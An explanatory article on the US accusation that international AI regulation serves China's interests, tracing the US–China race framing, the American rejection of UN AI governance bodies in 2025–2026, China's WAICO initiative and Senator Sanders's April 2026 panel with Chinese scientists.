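# The accusation that international AI regulation serves China's interests, and its use in US politics

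## What the accusation claims and where it came from

In American politics, opponents of international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) often say that such rules would help China. Politicians, officials, investors and industry groups have all made this accusation, against both modest plans for scientific cooperation and proposals to halt the most advanced research. The accusation draws on the race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win.

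In the spring of 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, replied that Chinese propaganda was urging Americans to stop building data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

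Kelly's complaint was about who stands behind the calls for restraint, and Bessent's about who would write the rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, had used yet another version in 2024, when they warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The accusation bundles three claims:

- The effect claim: international rules would slow the United States more than China, whatever their advocates intend.
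- The rule-setting claim: international bodies would let Beijing shape the rules to its advantage.
- The influence claim: the Chinese state funds, directs or uses the advocates of restraint.

### What each claim needs

The effect claim holds only if rules would slow American developers in practice, and Chinese developers would either escape the rules or lose less by obeying them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons to expect this. First, the American legal system enforces treaties, whereas they think the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed. Second, China is behind in both models and the hardware to run them, so it gains when the United States slows down. The second reason mostly depends on the first. If both countries stopped at the same time, the gap between them would stay the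 same, and China would catch up only if it kept going. The exception is a cap on the most capable systems, which would bind the United States first and let China catch up to the cap.

A reliable way for the parties to verify each other's compliance would therefore count heavily against the effect claim. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for each country only if it has enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

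In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that a country gains from dropping its own AI safety rules only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules would have slowed it significantly, and the extra speed makes it more secure on balance. He rejects all three. On the first, he cites Stanford's AI Index to report that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. That measurement dates from early 2025, and a narrow lead could also be a reason to drop the rules, since a country two months ahead falls behind if it is delayed by three. Abiri's test also concerns only rules that bind one country, and a treaty that really bound both would be easier to defend.

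The rule-setting claim holds only if Beijing has real influence in the bodies concerned and wants things that Washington does not, and if the resulting rules matter to companies. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue carefully that this could happen. China has put forward a string of governance initiatives since 2023, and its own guidelines treat the safety of a model largely as the safety of the regime. For instance, a think tank under the Chinese industry ministry published a safety benchmark that covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. If such standards spread, American firms would face higher costs and awkward political choices abroad. Yet Wong and Fedasiuk allow that Chinese engagement may have been more performance than substance, and they conclude that the United States should join the multilateral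 bodies and help to shape them. Their conclusion is a problem for using the rule-setting claim as a reason to stay away, because American absence could help make the claim true. If Beijing's drafts regularly failed in one of these bodies, that would be evidence against the claim.

The influence claim is about people, so supporting it requires evidence of payments, instructions, or networks of accounts that push an advocate's message from China. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who act in the United States for foreign principals to register, so a registration, or a conviction for failing to register, would be strong support. Evidence that domestic donors fund an organisation's whole budget, or that its members held their views long before Beijing took an interest, would count against the claim. Showing that China funds or directs someone requires documents. It is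 much easier to show that China "uses" someone, since Chinese state media can quote any American without his knowledge, and this leaves open whether he is right. A tie to China doesn't settle an argument either. Readers may well want to know that Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, but Stanford produces the AI Index.

Any one of the three claims can be true while the others are false. A policy can benefit a rival even if its advocates have no connection with that rival. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia has called export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, "misguided". Someone can think Nvidia's position helps China without thinking that the Chinese government wrote it. A government might also secretly pay for a campaign that changed nothing, or one that would have hurt that government if it had succeeded. And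 Chinese diplomats might get all the wording they wanted into standards that were too vague to slow anyone down.

### What "international AI regulation" covers

The accusation is also stronger against some proposals than others. The mildest proposals are shared testing standards and scientific panels that review evidence and write reports. A panel takes nothing away from any developer, so the claim about effects hardly applies to it. With standards, the main question is who writes them.

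Red lines go further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a statement from a 2024 dialogue in Beijing whose signatories called for limits on AI, including that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The most restrictive proposal is a binding treaty. It might limit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or forbid the development of superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The effect claim is strongest against such a treaty, which would probably have to restrict compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models.

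Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a problem for every scheme in this range because no agreement can recall a model that people have already copied. They also complicate the accusation. Wong and Fedasiuk note that cheap Chinese open-weight models are spreading quickly and may entrench Chinese standards, which would happen with or without an international body.

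Many of the people who speak of an AI race support export controls, even though these controls regulate AI development across borders. The accusation is so directed at rules that bind the United States, not at AI regulation in general. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts how the controls began with restrictions on particular firms and widened to cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support.

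### How the race framing took hold, 2017–2024

American fears of losing an AI race to China date mostly from July 2017, when China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world by 2030. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing". They also noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily long before the government set any targets, which most later accounts left out.

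Americans put the plan to use at once. According to Transformer, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for billions of dollars in public funding, warning American intelligence officials that his company had to keep pace with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most cognitive work. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

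Mark Zuckerberg applied the argument to regulation in 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the center of a scandal over Facebook users' data. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which kinds of regulation would not help. VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* quotes his answer. He accepted that companies should obtain special consent for face recognition, but said Americans still had to be able to innovate in that area, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

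For the next few years, China was used at least as much to argue for spending. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for a five-fold rise in Pentagon AI spending, more federal research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, but came to worry about China in particular, as a state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Sweeping export controls followed in October 2022.

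The first prominent call to restrain America's own frontier AI development came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That same year, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay against AI safety regulation, in which he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not.

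Andreessen was frank about how well invoking China worked. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, reports his remarks on Joe Rogan's podcast that July. Andreessen said he could have two conversations with the same person in Washington. In the first, the government disliked technology companies and wanted to damage them. Once China came up, the same person wanted American companies to succeed and to "beat the Chinese". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who is critical of the race framing, told Transformer that this was an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Andreessen also gave substantive reasons for concern, saying that China's leaders see AI as a tool of population control and sell surveillance systems to other governments. Those reasons may be good, but the change in attitude he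 described would have been just as useful to an investor if they were not.

By 2024, the idea of an AI race had entered official advice, with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

### What witnesses told the Senate

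In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined how such talk reached legislators. The study covered about fifteen hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. In one count, Leach lists ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but in describing the method, Leach puts the number of people who testified at 21.

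Three shared ideas came out of this: that AI has tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies build technology that carries the country's values and interests. China came up under the third idea, called "AI nationalism". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI is required to reinforce Communist Party values and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. William Dally of Nvidia wanted to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran DeepMedia AI, warned the senators against adopting regulations that China had put in place.

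Gupta objected that state-driven rules would resemble China's. This differs from the accusation, because a rule can resemble China's without benefiting China. Dally's remark is closer to the effect claim. None of the passages that Leach prints accuses an advocate of regulation of working for Beijing. Even the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, did not mention China when he dismissed the pause letter; he thought a pause would not happen because companies were in a gold rush. Leach is an open critic of the industry and selects representative quotations without counting them, so the study is good evidence of the forms the argument took but not of how often people used it.

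### Who has promoted the framing

The fullest account of who has promoted the framing is a study that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released in April 2026. "When the Chips are Down" traces how technology companies and investors have used the idea of a race with China to advance policies such as export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The Transformer article draws largely on that study.

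It finds that two rival camps have drawn opposite policies from the same premise. Under President Biden, a circle that included Schmidt, the think tank RAND and the AI company Anthropic argued that AGI might come soon and bring lasting dominance, so the United States should deny China chips. Under President Trump, advisers with ties to investors such as Andreessen Horowitz have doubted that AGI is near. They define winning as the world running on American technology, and some would sell China the chips. Companies have used the race to argue for whatever they wanted. In its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

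The article also argues that Chinese policy does not look like a rush to build AGI, and that the framing damages cooperation. It concedes that some advocates are sincere. This concession is necessary because an argument can be true even if a company profits from it.

The article also discloses that Transformer's primary funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It has funded RAND and another think tank that the article lists among those that shaped Biden's policy, so it has supported both the outlet that published the article and think tanks the article discusses.

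### The case for racing, and the first replies

Supporters of the race framing have a serious argument, which Amadori and colleagues reconstruct as the "dominance doctrine". It rests on the premise that AI systems will soon do most AI research. Each advance would then speed up the next, and a small lead would grow until nobody could close it. The leader could use that lead to build new weapons and perhaps defenses that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Anyone who believes this, and that China's government would use such power to entrench authoritarian rule, has good reason to treat a few months' delay as a disaster. The argument is also the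 best answer to Abiri's point about short-lived leads.

Aschenbrenner still wants the United States to offer China a deal on nonproliferation and safety norms, but only once it is clear that America will win. He disagrees with advocates of an early agreement about when to make the deal. Dodge and Hochberg are more pessimistic. They expect China to join an agreement only so far as its leaders see a comparative advantage in it.

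Replies to the race framing appeared within weeks of the pause letter. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published one in April 2023. Its later *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. This point concerns motives and does not rebut the dominance doctrine. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the doctrine itself in "AI is not an arms race", published in *Time* on 31 May 2023. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she again argued that companies and countries are plainly going fast, but that doing so is not clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds.

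The dominance doctrine assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Rendall and his co-authors say no one can count on this, and that a race makes loss of control more likely because it weakens safety practices. If they are right, the rules could slow the United States more than China, and that could still be a weak reason to reject them.

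## The US refusal of UN-led AI governance, 2025–2026

The Trump administration has rejected any role for the United Nations (UN) in governing AI. China wants the UN to have a larger role, and has also founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. American officials rarely relied on the rule-setting claim, even though it should be at its strongest here. In most of their statements, they objected to international control of AI by anyone.

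### What American officials said

Vice President JD Vance outlined the administration's approach to AI on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology companies. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". A summary by the law firm Mintz, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), lists his four priorities: making American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and ensuring that workers benefit. He aimed his criticism of regulation mainly at Europe. He also promised that the United States would "never restrict our citizens' right to free speech", according to the Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United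 States was not among them, the Associated Press (2025) noted.

Vance referred to China by implication. According to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that "some authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance and to spread propaganda abroad, and he promised to block them. He objected to how such governments use AI, but did not suggest that they would write the rules.

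In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked "Global AI Governance", more because he feared central control than because of China. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, did name China. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) observes that on diplomacy, the plan aims to counter "Chinese influence in international governance bodies" and sets out no agenda of its own. On the government's website for the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". If that is right, standards depend much more on market share than on votes in international committees.

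In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the technology's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss policy. The resolution creating them passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025). On the same day, the United States demanded a recorded vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, but it did not demand one on the AI resolution.

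Four weeks later Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that he also said the path to a flourishing future did not lie in "bureaucratic management". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* reports that he dismissed worry about existential risk as an "ideological fixation". An admiring American commentary, the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, interpreted his message as meaning that the UN would not dictate American policy. The United States then told the UN committee that handles disarmament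 that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive" and that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty".

By February 2026, the administration was no longer willing to let the scientific panel pass, and it forced a vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The reference to strategic competition is the closest her statement comes to mentioning China.

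Kratsios repeated his position eight days later at a summit in New Delhi, where he said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026) and again criticised bureaucracy and centralised control. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for chips and AI, that governments should see AI as an opportunity and not "primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative. When the Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July, the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

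The US explicitly invoked China again in August 2026, in a draft State Department letter seen by Reuters. The letter, intended for the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI opportunity, warned that countries joining China's rival framework would probably lose their place in the American coalition. It read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (quoted in *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026).

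The Action Plan and the draft letter named China, while the public refusals at the UN and the summits were based on sovereignty, free speech and innovation. Diplomats may have had China in mind without saying so. But an objection based on sovereignty would stand even if China had no AI industry, and would apply equally to rules written in Brussels. The official record is therefore weak evidence that Washington stayed out because of Beijing, which is a separate question from whether Beijing could use these bodies.

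### What China proposed

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and it calls the UN the "main channel" for global governance. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* (2025).

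In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to development and national sovereignty. A group of about eighty countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia, had proposed it. On 5 May 2026 China's vice minister of science and technology told a UN meeting that China should help shape UN-led frameworks for building and using AI. Basu expected China to use WAICO to settle positions among friendly governments before coordinating them at the UN.

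Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, signed the agreement creating WAICO on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and the next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Nine more countries had signed by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

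A week after the signing, China published a position paper for a UN meeting on digital security, arguing that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths in technology. American diplomats had also been defending national sovereignty, but they used the idea to keep international bodies from regulating American companies, while Beijing uses it to protect each government's right to control what AI systems may say to its citizens. If every country followed the Chinese principle, nobody could impose Chinese rules on the United States, but any government could impose similar rules on American products sold in its market.

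### How Chinese rules could reach American companies

Wong and Fedasiuk, two China specialists at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, worry about sales into those markets. Their argument about US technology leadership begins with Chinese domestic law. Since 2023, any generative model offered to the Chinese public has had to reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry. Under the technical standard TC260-003, developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and blacklist the source if more than five percent contain "illegal and negative" information. The effects remain wherever the model is used. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, and the political slant remains even when researchers remove the basic filters from downloaded copies.

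The next step is the spread of these rules abroad, for which they describe three routes:

- International standards bodies. Chinese authorities reported filing 505 proposals with the two main ones in 2025, and Chinese organisations tried to lead work on 285 standards.
- Regional agreements. China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to launch an AI safety network in 2026 and to pursue a joint plan modeled on China's own strategy for adopting AI.
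- Infrastructure. Since 2017, Chinese companies have funded or won contracts for digital projects in 106 countries, worth more than $22 billion in total. A government that buys its data centers from Huawei and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules as well.

If a country copies China's AI rules, Chinese models will already comply. An American company would have to build a special version for that market, leave the market to Chinese competitors, or censor its product and accept the damage to its reputation. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it ran a censored search engine from 2006 until it withdrew in 2010. Developers in the country that copied the rules would then get used to Chinese models and build their applications on them, which would make the models harder to displace. Wong and Fedasiuk see the European Union as an example of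 how burdensome separate rules can be. Apple has delayed several AI features there and blames the EU's competition rules.

The first step is well documented, but the later ones are less so. The number of proposals measures how hard China is trying, and Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether it reflects skill or a preference for volume. They point to joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia but give no example of another country that audits training data as China does. They consider infrastructure the most consequential route. That route depends mostly on commercial contracts, so Washington's refusal to support a UN panel does not block it.

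They still recommend that the United States take part in the multilateral bodies, look for common ground with Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Canada and India, and promote rules that suit its own interests. They admit that Americans must first agree on what they want other countries to do with AI.

### What these bodies could do to an American company

The scientific panel has no power over any company. It publishes an annual report on existing research. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The members come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. Minkara, writing for the UN's information center in Washington, says they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international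 organisations.

Governments can still have legitimate worries about individual panel members. Ukraine abstained in February because it believed the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a state-owned bank. A similar objection to a Chinese member would be evidence for the rule-setting claim, but in the UN's account of the meeting, the United States complained about the panel's mandate.

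The panel does not look like a Chinese project either. Spain and Costa Rica steered the negotiations that created it, and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for its members alongside Russia and China, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a "core issue". The panel's first report discusses the gap between countries, but it also has a section on human rights, information and democracy, which Beijing probably would not have prioritized.

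The Global Dialogue is weaker still. All 193 member states can attend and talk, but its mandate so far covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. China's priorities do have support in the Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, while most other groups ranked safety first. This support may help China write the text of a final document, but it would not make that document legally binding. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States has a veto there.

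WAICO could do more. Its founding agreement, which Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed article by article, covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions include aligning members' governance rules and technical standards, matching supply with demand and encouraging open-source development. Its Council decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If all 29 original signatories were members, the quorum would be 20, and a decision with exactly 20 members voting would need 14 votes. (Magliveras counts 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.) The voting rules he describes don't give China a veto, though it hosts the organisation and has done most of the work of creating it.

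Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules that the UN might then draw on. If someone asked the scientific panel to draft a legal instrument, he asks, how could WAICO's work not be one of its cornerstones? This is the best argument for the rule-setting claim, because it shows how a body with few powers today could influence a treaty later. But Magliveras also says the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI, and the panel's mandate is to assess evidence. The United States could also decline to join any resulting treaty.

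Beijing therefore cannot use the panel, the Dialogue or WAICO to bind an American company at home. It could reach American companies abroad if WAICO's members turned shared guidelines into national law, much as a voluntary technical standard becomes compulsory for exporters once a government writes it into its regulations or purchasing rules. Brazil and Indonesia are large enough markets for this to matter. But each government would have to choose to do it, and a company that disliked the result could stay out of that market, with the consequences that Wong and Fedasiuk describe. This supports a narrower version of the rule-setting claim, limited to export markets, but gives little support to the idea that international bodies would let China govern American AI.

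### Whether Chinese safety concerns are real

The rule-setting claim also depends on Beijing wanting something different from Washington. The two governments clearly differ on political censorship, but their interests may overlap on the most serious dangers of frontier models. American critics, however, often doubt that Chinese talk of safety is sincere.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, using dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. Its members describe the association as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit at which Vance spoke. The association links existing institutions, such as Tsinghua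 University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

The study finds that these experts "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". It traces Chinese interest in the subject to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, several years before Beijing launched its first global governance initiative in 2023. This timing suggests that they did not take up the subject simply to serve Chinese diplomacy.

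We can't predict what the government will do from their sincerity. Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to test frontier models itself, and its creation put no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. They think the government backed it mostly to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home was economic growth. The study dates from June 2025, so it doesn't cover anything that has changed since.

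Some of the association's member institutions run their own tests. Some of these check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, and others check for outputs that the government thinks would harm China's image. One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is the think tank whose safety benchmark covers "sensitive politics". At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, it launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and methods for evaluating models. Americans would benefit from a shared test for chemical weapons advice, but not from one for opinions about Taiwan. It would be easier for the United States to keep the two kinds of test separate if it took part in the discussions.

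### The cost of staying away

Critics of the refusal say it leaves AI governance to China. Within weeks of the Paris speech, Knight (2025) argued in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* that American leadership was the best counter to Chinese influence. Basu adds that, besides voting against UN bodies, the administration has cut the budget and staff of the State Department's cyber diplomacy and squeezed the groups the department paid to resist Chinese proposals on norms and standards. At the start of 2026, it also left the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. Chinese companies, academics and state-organised associations have moved into the gap.

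Supporters of the refusal reply that taking part gives a body authority, and that the body may later claim powers its first members did not intend. In the General Assembly every country has one vote, so the United States can attend and still lose, as it did by 117 to 2. But that vote is a poor test of what participation could achieve, because the United States was trying to block a list of scientists that nearly all its allies supported, and it offered them no alternative. American companies and engineers should have a better chance in technical standards bodies, where much depends on who brings a workable draft.

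China's gains are harder to judge. Basu's May 2026 assessment that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions is out of date, because by July 29 countries had signed the agreement to create one of them, WAICO. The organization can begin work once three countries ratify the agreement, but Magliveras warns that its future will be in doubt if few others follow. One expert in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but warns Europe not to dismiss it.

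China's success may depend more on its products than on its diplomacy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's overtures would gain little support without Chinese companies' capable, cheap open-weight models. It also cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed limiting foreign downloads of those models, which would weaken their appeal. The White House similarly expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the standards.

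Many governments would rather deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement in July. Its president said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Kazakhstan is presumably one of the governments that the State Department would ask to choose a side in its draft letter.

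## Senator Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists, April 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, chaired a panel at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026 to argue for working with China on AI safety. The United States had voted against the UN's scientific panel less than three months earlier. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes, and two of the four guests joined by video from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* called Sanders the only prominent politician then seeking serious international cooperation on the dangers of AI.

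The panel had no power to bind anyone, and nobody on it proposed the text of an agreement. Several of the best-known critics objected before it began, so they were objecting to the guest list rather than to anything the guests had said. The episode is therefore a good test of the argument that a speaker's ties to the Chinese state discredit what he says.

### The speakers and their posts

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. David Krueger researches AI at the University of Montreal. By Sanders's account, Krueger started another 2023 appeal, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

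Xue Lan studies science and technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he is dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance. He also chairs the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which is backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Fox News. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on the same committee. Sanders introduced Xue as a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Zeng as a member of the UN's advisory board on AI.

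Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in Donald Trump's first term, called Xue and Zeng "top Chinese AI officials" in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026). That overstates their rank, since they are academics who advise the government. Despite the headline, neither left China. Their advice does seem to have some influence. Xue told the panel that his committee had worked on the governance principles that preceded China's main AI laws. Fox News also quotes one of the two, apparently Zeng under a garbled name, as telling *Time* that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees".

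### What they said

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a full transcript. Sanders first asked whether scientists who warn that AI could wipe out humanity were exaggerating. Tegmark and Krueger said the warnings were too mild. Tegmark put the risk of ending civilisation well above 20 percent if development continues without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acts. Zeng gave no figure, but said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe, and no practical way to do it. He added that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a statement calling for its development to stop.

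Zeng "respectfully" disagreed with Krueger, who thought that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. Zeng described AI as a mirror. His institute had sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes and found that each matched something people already do to one another. He thought that if people treated animals and each other better, they might be able to build a "super altruistic" AI. He added that he was not against powerful AI as such.

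Xue spoke mostly about governance. He called the existing international efforts, including the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, regulation that moves more slowly than the technology, and geopolitics. When Sanders asked what China was doing, Xue described an approach in which regulators act quickly and fix gaps later, work with companies, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. Companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments. He said the system still had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

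Sanders called for dialogue and cooperation. He regretted that countries had not agreed a treaty on AI as they had on nuclear weapons, and recalled that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had negotiated despite the hostility between their governments. He specified in his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* of 11 May that the treaty should ban superintelligence, and his office announced a bill with the same aim in September.

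### The criticisms

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the rule-setting claim in a post before the event, attacking Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". This prediction was mostly wrong. Xue and Zeng explained Chinese regulation and suggested joint work. The advice about American law came from Tegmark, who wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before they sell a product, as sandwich shops and drug makers must. The closest either Chinese speaker came to giving such advice was Zeng's view that superintelligence should be stopped, which would apply to American companies too.

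Bessent also wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. Taken literally, this would rule out a British or Japanese standard as well as a Chinese one. It is also hard to reconcile with what American diplomats were telling the UN, where they rejected global governance in the name of national sovereignty. Other countries could raise the same objection to a global standard written in Washington.

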